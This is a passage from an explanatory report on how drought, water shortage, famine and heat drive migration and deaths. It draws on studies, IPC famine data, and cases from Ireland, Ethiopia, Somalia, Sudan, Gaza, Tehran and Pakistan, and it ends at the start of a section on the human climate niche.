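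However, in arid areas where farmers grew rice, sugar cane or cotton, access to irrigation increased the number of people who left in dry years. Cheap water encourages farmers to plant crops that need a lot of it, and these suffer most when the supply runs short.

Irrigation and groundwater pumping make it harder to measure how much migration drought causes. Fixed effects remove only the differences in irrigation that stay constant over time. If a government builds a canal just as the rains begin to fail, the canal keeps people in place and the estimated effect of drought will be too small. If farmers have emptied an aquifer over thirty years and then leave during a drought, the estimate will include migration that was largely due to pumping. The two causes are also hard to separate because farmers pump more in dry years.

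Zaveri and colleagues cite the Indian state of Gujarat, where well-off farmers moved to cities when the water table fell, instead of changing their crops or using water more efficiently. They also cite Kenya's Lorian swamp, which used to sustain herders through the dry season. Commercial growers upstream diverted the river that fed the swamp, other users pumped out the groundwater beneath it, and people now leave the area. Neither shortage would show up in a rainfall record, so a study based on rainfall can miss migration caused by water shortage as well as overstate climate's role.

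### Why studies disagree

Research on rainfall and internal migration has produced contradictory results for decades. *Climate variability and migration in the Philippines* (Bohra-Mishra, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2017) lists studies in which less rain led to more migration in Tanzania, Mali and Burkina Faso. It also lists studies that found no robust effect in Pakistan, and one in which rainfall was the least important predictor of internal moves in rural Ecuador.

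The studies disagree partly because a failed rainy season has different consequences in an irrigated valley than on a dry savanna, and partly because they use different methods. In the meta-analysis, studies that measured conditions and migration over five or ten years found smaller effects than those that used single years. Part of this gap may arise because the longer measurements miss people who leave and return within the period.

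Estimates also depend on which variables a study controls for. Studies that controlled for income reported effects 0.012 standard deviations smaller, and those that controlled for conflict reported effects 0.026 smaller. Both differences are large compared with the average effect of 0.021. If a drought ruins a family's harvest and the family leaves because it has no income, controlling for income removes the effect the researcher wants to measure. The same applies to controlling for conflict wherever drought contributes to fighting, and researchers dispute whether it did in Syria.

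Readers who find studies by following references can also get a one-sided picture. *Environmental migration?*, a 2024 meta-analysis, grouped papers by the sources they cite and found four clusters, which differed in both methods and results.

*Drought is associated with human migration in agriculture-dependent middle-income countries* (Mazzoleni, Di Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) examined farming regions from 2000 to 2019. Drought was a major predictor of migration in about 11% of them, mostly in middle-income countries, but social and economic factors mattered more overall. The 11% is a share of regions, while the World Bank's 10% is a share of a rise in migration, so the similarity between the two figures is a coincidence.

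The estimate for Somalia, where five rainy seasons in a row failed, is much larger. Wolde, D'Odorico and Rulli (2026) attribute more than three-quarters of the country's environmental migration to a lack of water for crops and livestock. That total excludes people who fled fighting, so the estimate doesn't apply to all Somali migration.

Drought can have a strong effect on migration in the Middle East and North Africa even though, according to the World Bank, war and unemployment drive more migration there. The effect is measured relative to the ordinary number of moves between provinces, and a 30% increase in that number may still be small compared with the number of people a war displaces.

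### When a city runs short of water

Drought mostly makes rural people move by destroying their income. City dwellers' wages rarely depend on rain, so a water shortage has to become severe before it threatens their reason for living in the city. Predictions that a water shortage would empty a city have so far been wrong.

People did not leave Cape Town or Chennai en masse when water ran short. In early 2018, officials in Cape Town announced "Day Zero", the date on which they expected to shut off most of the city's taps. They limited residents to 50 litres a day each, people cut their use, and the winter rains came before a shutoff was needed. When Chennai's main reservoirs ran dry in 2019, the authorities brought in water by truck and train.

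Tehran has been short of water for longer. In November 2025 President Masoud Pezeshkian warned that the authorities might have to evacuate the capital if it didn't rain. Circle of Blue's *Satellite Imagery Shows Tehran’s Accelerating Water Crisis* (2025) attributed the shortage to mismanagement as well as an unprecedented drought. By August 2026 the city was in its sixth year of drought and its five dams were 26% full, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Tahran'daki barajların doluluk oranı yüzde 26'ya geriledi*. Yet the city had not been evacuated, and residents were still using about 180 litres each a day. In mid-November 2026 the dams were 20% full despite recent rain, APA (2026) reported.

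People could stay partly because 180 litres left them room to cut back. At Cape Town's limit of 50 litres, the same amount of water would last more than three times as long. Governments can also divert water from farms, which use far more than households in most dry countries. That protects the city but may force more people to leave farming areas. Unlike in the water shortage, people left Tehran in large numbers during the twelve-day war of 2025.

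Water shortages can still slow a city's growth, by up to 12% when the deficit is severe, according to Zaveri and colleagues, who tracked economic activity by the brightness of lights at night. Large cities and those in dry climates coped better, which suggests that small towns in normally wet regions may be more vulnerable than the cities best known for water shortages. Slower growth means fewer jobs for people arriving from drought-stricken farms.

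This evidence does not rule out that some people have left Tehran because of the water shortage. Some families may have gone to relatives elsewhere, and some employers may have decided to expand in another city. Such moves would be gradual, hard to separate from the effects of war and a weak economy, and impossible to detect from reservoir readings.

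## Tracing the path from harvest failure to famine, flight and death

Droughts are common, but they rarely lead to famine. In most dry years, farmers lose income and animals, and some farmers move, but few people starve. Other things have to go wrong before a failed harvest becomes a famine, and these often also determine whether people can leave.

### What counts as famine

The standard definition belongs to the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a system that UN agencies, governments and aid organisations use to grade food crises. (It is unrelated to the IPCC, the climate panel.) An area can be in one of five phases: Minimal, Stressed, Crisis, Emergency or Famine. According to Better World Campaign's *IPC Famine Factsheet* (2025), Famine has three conditions:

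- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
- At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day.

FEWS NET (2024), an American famine-warning network, explains that deaths count towards a famine only if they result from starvation, or from malnutrition and disease, so people killed by shelling are not included.

For a million people, the death threshold works out as follows:

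2 ÷ 10,000 × 1,000,000 = 200 deaths a day, and 200 × 90 = 18,000 deaths in 90 days.

Surveys usually record deaths from all causes, so some of the 18,000 would have happened anyway. Somalia's death rate at the start of 2022 was about 0.33 per 10,000 people a day, according to UNICEF UK's *New study finds that 43,000 “excess deaths” may have occurred in 2022*. At that rate, about 3,000 people in a population of one million would die in 90 days. Subtracting them from the 18,000 leaves roughly 15,000 excess deaths.

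Famine classification measures intensity, so it is a poor guide to the total number of deaths. A town of 50,000 that just met the famine threshold of 2 deaths per 10,000 people per day would lose 900 people in 90 days. A population of one million with a rate of 1.9 would lose 17,100 over the same period, yet USAID's *IPC Explainer Graphic* (2023) puts that rate in the less severe Emergency phase.

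Somalia's last long drought killed far more people than many famines do. *Drought-attributable mortality in Somalia, 2015–2024* (Ouchtar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) estimates 71,100 excess deaths between January 2022 and June 2024, but UN Somalia describes famine as "narrowly averted". Deaths from all causes in that period totalled 612,600 in a population of 18.9 million, or about 0.36 per 10,000 people a day, less than a fifth of the famine threshold. Under this report's definitions, the 71,100 are direct deaths, not famine deaths.

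Hunger is much more common than famine. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimated that 673 million people were chronically undernourished in 2024. The IPC counts people who can't meet their food needs now, which is a more urgent problem. IPC's *Sudan* (2026), an analysis from May, put 19.5 million people in Crisis or worse. About 135,000 of them were in Catastrophe, the most extreme phase for a household, but no area met the conditions for Famine.

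A famine may also go undeclared because data are missing. In Um Baru, a district of North Darfur, a survey found 52.9% of children acutely malnourished, far above the 30% famine threshold. Fighting kept most aid workers out, and the IPC warned that conditions there were probably under-reported.

### Lost access to food and political choice

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people usually starve because they lose access to food, and that this can happen even when the total supply falls only slightly. Sen used the word "entitlement" for the food a person can grow, earn, trade for or claim from the state.

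The example of the millet-farming family shows how fast an entitlement can shrink. In an ordinary year its six goats would buy 1,000 kg of grain. Once the drought had halved the price of goats and doubled the price of millet, they would buy only 250 kg, so the family lost three-quarters of its reserve before any of them died. Ouchtar and colleagues found that the rate at which Somalis could exchange livestock for cereals also fell sharply in both of Somalia's recent droughts.

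Sen's best-known case was Bengal in 1943, where he estimated that around three million people died. He calculated that the food supply was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had driven up the price of rice much faster than rural wages. Critics have argued that the harvest statistics were unreliable and that plant disease had destroyed more of the crop than Sen thought.

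In *Mass Starvation* (2017), Alex de Waal, a researcher on famine in Africa, argued that modern famines are mainly political acts, in which people in power starve others deliberately or pursue a war or policy knowing that others will starve. A drought may start the crisis, but governments and aid agencies now have enough food, transport and warning to stop almost any drought from becoming a famine. Sen's theory assumes that people lose food through markets and law, so it deals poorly with a soldier who burns a granary, as Sen acknowledged.

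Sen's argument is wrong for any famine in which the food available, even if shared equally, was too little to keep everyone alive. De Waal's is wrong if the authorities made a serious effort to relieve the hunger and people still died on the scale of a famine.

### Six crises compared

The deaths in this table are excess deaths where an estimate exists.

| Crisis | Main causes | Deaths | People who moved |
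|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1845–1851 | Potato blight, inadequate relief, evictions | About 1 million | More than 1 million emigrated |
| Ethiopia, 1983–1985 | Drought, war against rebels | 400,000 to 1 million | About 600,000 resettled by the state; several hundred thousand fled to Sudan |
| Somalia, 2010–2012 | Drought, war, late and obstructed aid | About 256,000 | 154,450 newly registered at Dadaab in Kenya, January–November 2011; many more moved within Somalia |
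| Somalia, 2022–2024 (no famine declared) | Drought, insecurity, high food prices | 71,100 (range 28,200 to 125,100) | About 1.1 million drought movements within Somalia in 2022 |
| Sudan, since 2023 | War, sieges, obstructed aid; drought in 2026 | No reliable famine toll | 13 to 14 million over the war; 8.9 million displaced within Sudan in May 2026 |
| Gaza, 2025 | War and restricted supplies | More than 450 malnutrition deaths recorded, probably incomplete | Most of 2.1 million people, nearly all within Gaza |

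Ireland is the hardest case for Sen's argument. Some three million people there ate little but potatoes, and blight destroyed about a third of the crop in 1845 and at least three-quarters in 1846. Ireland exported grain during the famine, but the historian Cormac Ó Gráda has shown that the exports were small compared with the lost potatoes. In 1847 Ireland imported several times as much grain as it exported. So there was a food shortage in Ireland, though not in the United Kingdom as a whole, which governed Ireland and was then the richest state in the world.

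De Waal's argument explains the Irish famine better. In the summer of 1847, public soup kitchens fed about three million people a day, which shows that relief was possible. The government closed them that autumn and left Irish local taxpayers to fund relief. It also refused relief to tenants who kept more than a quarter of an acre, so many families had to give up their land to eat. Much of the death and displacement followed from these policies, not from the blight alone.

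In Ethiopia the rains failed, most severely in 1984. De Waal's *Evil Days* (1991) argued that hunger was nevertheless worst in the northern war zone, where the army bombed markets and restricted trade while fighting rebels. De Waal put the deaths at 400,000 or more, and attributed over half of them to human rights abuses that made the famine start earlier, grow more severe and spread further. The familiar figure of a million deaths comes from the UN. The government also moved about 600,000 people from the north to the south-west, many of them by force, and de Waal estimated that at least 50,000 died as a result.

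Somalia allows something closer to a controlled comparison. More rainy seasons in a row failed before 2023 than before the famine of 2011, but estimated deaths were much lower. In 2011 the armed group al-Shabaab barred many aid agencies from the south, and American anti-terrorism rules discouraged others from working there. Ouchtar and colleagues describe the response in 2011 as delayed and politically constrained. They estimate about 79,600 excess deaths in the drought of 2017–2019, when aid arrived sooner. The upper end of their range for the latest drought, 125,100 deaths, is about half the toll of 2010–2012.

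This supports de Waal, but not completely. The latest drought killed tens of thousands of people despite a large relief effort, so poverty, disease and failed rain can kill many people without anyone intending it. Climate change also contributed. World Weather Attribution, a group that studies how warming affects extreme weather, estimated in 2023 that climate change had made the Horn of Africa drought about 100 times more likely. This doesn't mean that warming caused every death, because insecurity and food prices also affected how many people died.

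The estimate that 91% of the latest deaths were among children under five is uncertain. Ouchtar and colleagues modelled child deaths separately from deaths at all ages, and the share falls to 70% with their alternative baseline. They had no recent census, and surveys missed densely populated parts of the south.

Sudan's famine dates from August 2024, according to allAfrica's *Soudan* (2026), and analysts confirmed famine in the besieged cities of El Fasher and Kadugli in 2025. By May 2026, the IPC found no area in Famine, but 14 at risk. It attributed the improvement in the two cities largely to starving people having relocated, a word that understates what happened in El Fasher. A paramilitary force captured that city amid mass killings in October 2025, and Space War describes it as largely depopulated.

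In May the IPC still expected an above-average Sudanese harvest. By October another IPC bulletin, *Sudan* (2026), reported severe drought across more than half the country, caused by El Niño, a recurring natural warming of the Pacific. Surveys in two South Darfur camps found 38% and 30.8% of children acutely malnourished, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). The World Food Programme still considered famine a major risk in late November.

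In allAfrica's *Famine in Sudan Is a Product of War, Not a Natural Disaster* (2026), a working group of the Somoud Alliance, a Sudanese political coalition, blames the famine on the war, restrictions on aid and lost livelihoods. The group has a political interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it, because the famine began two years before this drought. The drought is now worsening hunger that the war created.

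Nobody has a good count of Sudan's famine deaths. Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reports that the war has killed at least 59,000 people, and Arab News' *Almost 20 million people in Sudan still face acute hunger, monitors say* gives an estimate of hundreds of thousands, but neither figure counts deaths from hunger separately.

Weather played almost no part in the famine in Gaza, which the IPC confirmed in part of the territory in August 2025. A ceasefire in October allowed much more aid to enter, and the number of children in treatment for acute malnutrition fell from nearly 17,000 in August 2025 to about 2,900 in March 2026, according to IPC's *Gaza Strip* (2026). AP's *Famine has ended in Gaza* (2026) reported in July that the famine was over. All five governorates were then in Crisis, and the IPC estimated that 90% of the population would face high levels of acute hunger without food aid.

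*'Severe conditions in Gaza'?* (Halabi, 2026) reports that COGAT, the Israeli military body responsible for supplies to Gaza, rejected the July analysis, citing its own aid deliveries and calling the methods flawed. Still, such a rapid recovery in child nutrition is hard to explain except by better access to food and treatment.

Across the cases, Sen seems right that a national food shortage is neither necessary nor sufficient for famine, although Ireland's shortage was real and severe. De Waal's argument fits the recent famines best. So it would be a mistake to count everyone who flees a famine during a drought as a climate migrant.

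### What families do before they leave

Whole households usually leave only after trying almost everything else. In *Famine and Household Coping Strategies* (1988), Jane Corbett compared studies of food crises in Africa and found that families responded in a similar order. They start by eating less, gathering wild foods, borrowing, selling spare animals and sending someone away to work. If that isn't enough, they sell what they need to earn a living, such as breeding stock, tools or land, and they leave together when they have little left to protect.

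The order makes sense because the early steps are easier to undo. A family can make up for a skipped meal next month, but it may need years to replace a pair of oxen and may never recover an abandoned farm. De Waal saw this in Darfur during the 1984–1985 famine and described it in *Famine that Kills* (1989). People went hungry while they still had animals and seed because they were trying to preserve their way of life for after the famine.

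The millet family might follow the same course over eight months. They cut their meals after the harvest, then sell two goats to pay for the son's bus fare and other costs. They sell the remaining goats in the fourth month and eat their seed grain in the sixth. In the eighth, the parents, grandmother and children set out on foot, thinner and with nothing left to sell. The son left to try to prevent this second departure, and counting both simply as drought migration hides that difference, which is the most important one between them.

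War often breaks the sequence. People flee an attack with food still in the house, or a siege traps them after they have used up everything. In mid-2026, more than 70% of households in Gaza were still resorting to extreme measures such as begging or scavenging, but they couldn't leave the territory.

### Why crowded camps can raise the death rate

People who flee late are already weakened when they enter the conditions in which infections spread best. They share water and latrines with thousands of others, and many have missed their vaccinations. *Measles outbreaks in displaced populations* explains that measles is also more severe in crowded shelters because people there receive a larger dose of the virus.

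Polonsky, Ronsse and colleagues measured the effect at Dadaab in 2011 (*High levels of mortality, malnutrition, and measles, among recently-displaced Somali refugees*, 2013). They visited every household in a settlement outside Dagahaley camp and gathered data on 26,583 people. The death rate was 0.6 per 10,000 people a day before arrival and 1.0 afterwards. It was 1.5 among those who had been there for less than three months and 0.6 among those who had been there for more than six.

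Measles caused 4% of deaths before arrival and 22% of deaths after arrival. Many newcomers had settled outside the camp because Kenya had closed the border registration centre and no longer gave new arrivals plots of land. Until June 2011, Dagahaley had no centre that vaccinated people as they registered. Acute malnutrition among young children was less common in families that had stayed longer, at 9.4% after six months compared with 15.4% among the newest arrivals. Aid therefore probably improved nutrition while crowding spread disease.

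The journey may have been more dangerous than the camp. A survey described in *The Dadaab camps* found a death rate of 0.86 before departure and 1.94 on the way. But the confidence interval for the journey runs from 0.50 to 3.37, so travelling may have been no more dangerous than staying. Surveys of this kind also miss families in which everyone died, so the earlier rates are too low and the rise on arrival looks too large.

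Even an accurate rise in the death rate wouldn't show that people should have stayed at home. Take 10,000 people who walk to a camp:

- At their old death rate of 0.6, they would lose 54 people in 90 days.
- At the camp's early rate of 1.5, they lose 135.
- If famine had reached their village and raised the rate there to 2, staying would have cost 180 lives.

The move appears to have caused 81 deaths if we compare deaths before and after it, but in the last case it saved 45 people. The relevant comparison is with how many people would have died if they had stayed home, which nobody observes.

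*Excess mortality in refugees, internally displaced persons and resident populations* (Heudtlass, Speybroeck and Guha-Sapir, 2016) compared 1,759 death rates from emergencies between 1998 and 2012 with normal national rates. The median was 2.5 times normal for people displaced within their country and 1.5 times normal for people who hadn't moved. For refugees it was 0.94 times the normal rate in the host country, a difference that was not statistically significant.

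Crossing a border may protect people by taking them away from the fighting and towards organised aid. The data can't prove this, because people flee the worst places and the strongest may be the ones who reach another country. Most of the surveys also come from a few emergencies, mainly in Sudan, Somalia, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Ethiopia. Residents probably account for most of the deaths overall, because there are so many more of them.

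The refugee result has clear exceptions. About 9.9 million people fled from what is now Bangladesh to India in 1971. *Death toll among the Bangladeshi refugees of the 1971 war* found that cholera and shortages of food and medicine made conditions in the camps worse than those of the general population.

### When flight replaces death

Deaths and departures usually rise together in a famine because the same disaster causes both, so the pattern doesn't show that moving kills people. A family may survive by leaving even while both totals rise across the country.

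Ó Gráda and Kevin O'Rourke argued in *Migration as Disaster Relief* (1997) that emigration saved lives during Ireland's Great Famine, but that many of the poorest couldn't pay the fare. Roughly one in five people who sailed to Canada in 1847 died on the voyage or soon after landing, many of them from typhus, while death rates on ships to New York were far lower.

Flight is most likely to prevent deaths when people leave early, with some money, by an open road, for a place with food, clean water and vaccines. It can add to deaths when soldiers force people out, as in Ethiopia's resettlement, or when exhausted families crowd into places with poor services. In Somalia's latest drought, Bay and Banadir, where many displaced people gather, were among the regions with the most excess deaths, while the north-east had relatively low mortality despite severe hunger. This comparison is only suggestive,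 since the regions also differ in security and health care.

Deaths can rise with little displacement when nobody can leave. Parts of North Darfur were close to this in May 2026. People were hiding in the bush with very little food, and insecurity was increasingly blocking the usual escape route to Chad.

### How warming could affect harvests and hunger

Heat shortens the time crops have to fill their grain, and drought cuts growth. *Temperature increase reduces global yields of major crops in four independent estimates* (Zhao et al., 2017) combines different methods and estimates that each degree Celsius of global warming reduces yields by 7.4% for maize, 6.0% for wheat, 3.2% for rice and 3.1% for soybeans. If warming reached 2.8°C by 2100, the world would be about 1.7°C warmer than the 2011–2020 average, and a simple extrapolation gives losses of about 13% for maize and 10% for wheat.

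Those numbers leave out adaptation, better varieties and the fertilising effect of carbon dioxide, which helps wheat, rice and soybeans much more than maize. Including the carbon dioxide effect can turn a projected loss into a gain. *Climate impacts on global agriculture emerge earlier in new generation of climate and crop models* (Jägermeyr et al., 2021) projected 24% less maize but 18% more wheat by the end of the century in a very high emissions scenario. Some researchers doubt that crops in real fields, short of nutrients and water, will gain that much.

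Estimates based on how farmers actually respond to warming also suggest that losses remain after adaptation. *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren et al., 2025) uses data from more than 12,000 regions and estimates that each degree of warming cuts food production by about 120 kilocalories per person a day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. It projects that adaptation and rising incomes will offset about a third of the losses by the end of the century.

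The IPCC's 2022 assessment projected that climate change could put between 8 million and 80 million more people at risk of hunger in 2050. That would equal 1% to 12% of the number who were undernourished in 2024. Most of the range comes from assumptions about poverty, population and trade. The projections cover chronic hunger, and the models behind them don't include sieges or blocked aid convoys, so they can't be used to estimate how many people will die in famines or flee them.

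### Failures in several grain regions at once

One bad harvest matters less when other regions can export, so the danger is that several major producers fail in the same year. *Future warming increases probability of globally synchronized maize production shocks* (Tigchelaar et al., 2018) estimates this risk for the United States, Brazil, Argentina and Ukraine, which supplied 87% of maize exports. The chance that all four would lose more than 10% of their production in the same year is close to zero today, but rises to 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C.

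The 86% is the probability of losses relative to today's average harvest, assuming today's varieties and growing areas. In the model, the average American harvest falls by nearly half at 4°C, so an ordinary year, not just an unusually bad one, counts as a failure. New varieties or a northward shift in planting would lower the probability.

*Increasing risks of multiple breadbasket failure under 1.5 and 2 °C global warming* (Gaupp et al., 2019) gives much higher numbers for the lower temperatures. It estimates that the risk of simultaneous failure in the main maize regions rises from 6% to 40% at 1.5°C and 54% at 2°C. Both studies find a rising risk, but their percentages aren't comparable, because Gaupp and colleagues counted weather associated with poor yields in the past, whereas Tigchelaar and colleagues required a 10% production loss in each of the four countries.

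A 10% fall from the 2025 world cereal harvest of around 3 billion tonnes would remove about 300 million tonnes. Stocks are roughly three times that loss, though China holds about half of them. Animals also eat more than a third of the world's cereals, and people could eat some of that grain instead. So a single failure of this size wouldn't leave the world without enough food. Whether repeated or much larger losses could lead to a global catastrophe is a separate question.

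The immediate harm would come through higher prices, as Sen's argument suggests. Michael Roberts and Wolfram Schlenker estimated in 2013 that diverting about 5% of the world's staple calories to American ethanol would raise food prices by about 30%. A household that spends half its income on staples would need another 15% of its income to buy the same food after such a rise. Governments can make this worse by banning grain exports, as Russia did with wheat after its 2010 drought.

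### Will there be more food per person?

According to the FAO, the world's food supply rose from about 2,200 kilocalories per person a day in the early 1960s to nearly 3,000 in recent years, while the population more than doubled. In most projections, food production keeps growing, but climate change slows the growth.

By a rough calculation, food output could grow faster than population through 2050 despite warming. Hultgren and colleagues expect warming to cut yields by about 8% by 2050, and the UN expects about 18% more people than in 2025. To keep food per person the same, output would have to grow by 28% over the 25 years before counting the loss from warming (1.18 ÷ 0.92), or about 1% a year. World cereal output has grown by nearly 2% a year since 2000. If growth slowed to 1.5% before counting that loss, the world would still have about 13% more cereal per person in 2050.

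The past growth relied partly on more fertiliser and on groundwater that some regions are using up, so it may not continue. Still, yields would have to be much lower than most projections before food per person fell far below today's level. In a 2021 meta-analysis of studies of food demand and hunger, van Dijk and colleagues found that the number of people at risk of hunger might change by −91% to +30% between 2010 and 2050 with climate change included, compared with an upper end of +8% without it. Warming makes the bad outcomes worse, but economic growth and inequality affect the result more.

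More food per person doesn't rule out famine, because the people at risk may be unable to buy it or reach it. In September 2026, about 5.1 million Somalis faced food insecurity classed as Crisis or worse, according to *A new risk of famine arises* (2026) by FSNAU, a food security monitoring unit for Somalia. Planned food aid would reach only 411,500 of them, about one in twelve, mainly because funding had collapsed. Displaced people in the city of Baidoa faced a risk of famine if El Niño brought worse floods than expected. In the district of Burhakaba, where analysts had warned of famine in April, acute malnutrition among children fell from 37.1% to 22.6% by August, largely because aid agencies had expanded health and nutrition services.

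## Measuring how heat affects migration

Heat hardly appears in displacement records, but research on longer-term moves suggests that these records miss a lot of heat-related migration. In the studies that *Climate variability and migration in the Philippines* reviews, unusual temperatures mostly lead to short moves within a country.

### Crops, outdoor work and the body

Heat can lower crop yields, reduce the work people can do outdoors, or endanger the body directly.

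Unusual warmth in 2010 made Pakistan's wheat ripen early and cut yields by 13%, according to *Heat Stress Increases Long-term Human Migration in Rural Pakistan* (Mueller, Gray and Kosec, 2014). Farmers who lose that much of their crop have less to spend, so the labourers and shopkeepers in their villages lose income too.

Heat impairs outdoor work at lower temperatures than those that endanger a person at rest, because physical effort heats the body. Safety rules often use the wet-bulb globe temperature, which combines air temperature, humidity, sunlight and wind. *Implications for workability and survivability in populations exposed to extreme heat* treats 26°C on this scale as a moderate risk for working people, 30°C as high and 34°C as extreme. *Quantifying the human cost of global warming* (Lenton, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that humid heat already causes labour losses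 equivalent to 148 million full-time jobs worldwide.

The danger to the body depends on the plain wet-bulb temperature, a different measure despite the similar name. People cool down mainly by sweating, and sweat cools them only if it evaporates. Wet-bulb temperature is measured with a thermometer that has a wet cloth around its bulb, which shows how far evaporation can lower the temperature. It equals the air temperature in saturated air, where nothing evaporates, and is much lower in dry air. By a standard approximation, the wet-bulb temperature is about 30.5°C in air at 39.5°C and 50% humidity, and about 21°C in air at 50°C and 5% humidity.

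The best-known limit on human heat tolerance is six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, which Sherwood and Huber proposed on theoretical grounds. In their model, the world would have to warm by 5°C to 7°C before such conditions occurred every year. Later models suggest that the Persian Gulf and South Asia could occasionally reach them at 3°C to 4°C of warming, according to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*.

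Laboratory experiments have since found that the body starts to overheat at lower temperatures. Researchers put volunteers in a climate chamber and look for the conditions in which core body temperature keeps rising. At Penn State this happened at about 31°C wet-bulb in humid air, even in young and healthy people. In *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) checked the limit by exposing people to conditions beyond it. Grist reports that they put it at 26°C to 31°C. *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults* found that older adults reach their limit sooner in every combination of heat and humidity it covers.

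The highest wet-bulb temperature people can tolerate varies, because very hot, dry air can heat the body faster than sweat can cool it. The simulations in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* put the limit for light daily activity at 33.3°C wet-bulb in warm, humid air but only 20.9°C in the hottest dry air. At an air temperature of 50°C or more, no level of humidity was sustainable.

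A person beyond these limits can't keep a stable body temperature but doesn't die immediately. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* estimates the limits of survival separately, at 25.8°C to 34.1°C wet-bulb for young adults and 21.9°C to 33.7°C for older ones. The ranges are wide because the limits depend on humidity and sun exposure.

These numbers apply to hours of exposure and are not thresholds for migration. A family can get through a dangerous afternoon in the shade, with wet clothes or in one cooled room. A district could exceed the limit for fifty hours a year and keep nearly all its residents, even as some old people and outdoor workers die. So far, most of the evidence that heat makes people move involves lost income.

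### Hot years in rural Pakistan

Mueller and colleagues had unusually good data for this question. Interviewers surveyed households in rural Pakistan in 1991 and traced their members in 2001 and 2012. The researchers followed 4,428 people from 583 households, each from the age of 15 until they moved or turned 40. This gives 44,791 person-years, each recording whether one person left for good that year.

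The statistical model estimates the odds of leaving, which are the probability of leaving divided by the probability of staying. It compares people in the same village at different times, as the drought studies do with regions. It also controls for wealth and family circumstances. The main heat variable is the average temperature from November to April, when wheat grows.

When that temperature was in the hottest quarter of the range, the odds of leaving the village were 11.2 times as high for men, and 2.2 times as high for women, as in years of moderate temperature. Very few people leave in a normal year, so even a large increase in the odds means that only a small share leave. When rainfall was also in the lowest quarter, the predicted share of men who left in a year rose from 1% to 12%, and the share of women from 2% to 5%.

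This result covers November to April, the cooler half of the year in Pakistan, so physical danger from heat is unlikely to explain most of the effect. Lost income is a better explanation. Using data from 1986 to 1991, Mueller and colleagues found that a hot season cut farm income by 36% and non-farm income by 16%. The farm estimate is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval that runs from a loss of about 1% to a loss of 70%.

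Flooding didn't increase long-term moves out of villages, although the floods of 2010 made some 14 million Pakistanis relocate temporarily. Relief may explain part of the difference, since flood victims received far more than people whose wheat had failed in the heat. The measure of flooding, deaths per province, was also crude and could have missed local effects.

Extreme heat also made poor people more likely to migrate. It multiplied the odds of leaving the village by 4.9 among people without land and by 2.7 among landowners. Mueller and colleagues suggest that people without land have less to lose by leaving, while landowners have to sell their fields or leave them untended. Many landless people also earn their living by selling goods and services to farmers, so a bad harvest reduces their income too.

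### Opposite effects in poor and middle-income countries

Across countries, the relationship between poverty and movement looks quite different. Cattaneo and Peri (2015), in *The Migration Response to Increasing Temperatures*, compared 116 countries between 1960 and 2000 to see whether those that warmed faster had more emigration, or more movement from the countryside to cities. In the published version, Cattaneo and Peri (2016) used 30 poor countries and 85 middle-income ones. Their method lets the effect of temperature differ between the two groups. In simplified form,

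Mᵢₜ = γ Tᵢₜ + γₚ (Tᵢₜ × Pᵢ) + controls,

where Mᵢₜ is the migration rate of country i in period t, Tᵢₜ its temperature, and Pᵢ equals 1 for a poor country and 0 otherwise. The effect of warming is γ in a middle-income country and γ + γₚ in a poor one.

Cattaneo and Peri found that warming increased migration to cities and abroad in middle-income countries, but reduced both in poor ones. They attribute the reduction to a lack of money for the journey, which other researchers also use to explain why people stay put during drought.

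Peri and Sasahara (2019), in *The Impact of Global Warming on Rural-Urban Migrations*, found the same split using data for small squares of land instead of whole countries. They project that warming will speed up migration to cities in middle-income countries such as Argentina and slow it in Malawi and Niger.

The Pakistani result doesn't necessarily contradict this. A landless man in Pakistan may live within a cheap bus ride of a town with jobs, which is less likely in Niger. But the disagreement means that a researcher who applies one country's effect to another could get even the direction wrong.

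### Asylum applications to the European Union

The most widely reported heat forecast comes from Missirian and Schlenker (2017). *Asylum Applications Respond To Temperature Fluctuations* compared asylum applications to the European Union from 103 countries in 2000–2014, an average of 351,000 a year, with the weather in those countries. More people applied when temperatures were further above or below about 20°C. The researchers measured temperature over each country's farmland in the growing season. They used the areas that grow maize, according to Axios' *Faced with rising temperatures, people may seek asylum*.

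They then applied this relationship to the climate of the late 21st century. With moderate emissions, asylum applications rise by 28%, or 98,000 a year. With very high emissions, they rise by 188%, or 660,000 a year. The moderate scenario is much closer to the 2.8°C of warming that current policies imply. Even the larger increase would bring the total to about a million a year, fewer than the EU received in 2015 at the height of the Syrian war.

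The rise is steep because of the shape of the curve. Suppose, for illustration, that the effect grows with the square of the distance from 20°C. If a country at 22°C warms by two degrees, the square goes from 4 to 16, an increase of 12. If a country at 26°C warms by the same amount, the square goes from 36 to 64, an increase of 28. In a country at 16°C, the same warming reduces the square by 12, so applications fall. A forecast for 2100 therefore depends heavily on the hot end of the curve, where average temperatures will be higher than in all or nearly all of the countries in the data.

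A critic quoted by National Geographic doubted that the original correlation was causal, because conflict and temperatures both rose after 2000 for separate reasons. Missirian and Schlenker replied that they had accounted for shocks common to all countries, and that short-term weather changes are random. This is a good answer for the years they studied.

The forecast is weaker than the correlation because it assumes everything else stays constant for most of a century, including the share of people who farm, the crops they plant and the borders they have to cross before they can apply. As with drought, people may also respond differently to a permanent change than to an unusual year.

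Studies of yearly temperature fluctuations could overestimate or underestimate how much long-term warming affects migration. Farmers who expect heat can switch to another crop, which would make the true response smaller than the estimate. But Mullins and Bharadwaj, in *Weather, Climate, and Migration in the United States*, found that Americans left counties in response to long-term changes in temperature and not short-term ones, so a study of yearly fluctuations would have found no effect. They think people were reacting to the climate they expected in the future.

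### How the human climate niche works

The largest numbers that writers connect with heat and migration come from the human climate niche, and researchers calculate them without using any data on migrants. Xu, Kohler and colleagues (2020), in *Future of the human climate niche*, introduced the current version. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the world's land into small squares, and find the population density and the mean annual temperature of each. The annual mean averages day and night, summer and winter, so 29°C is extremely hot.
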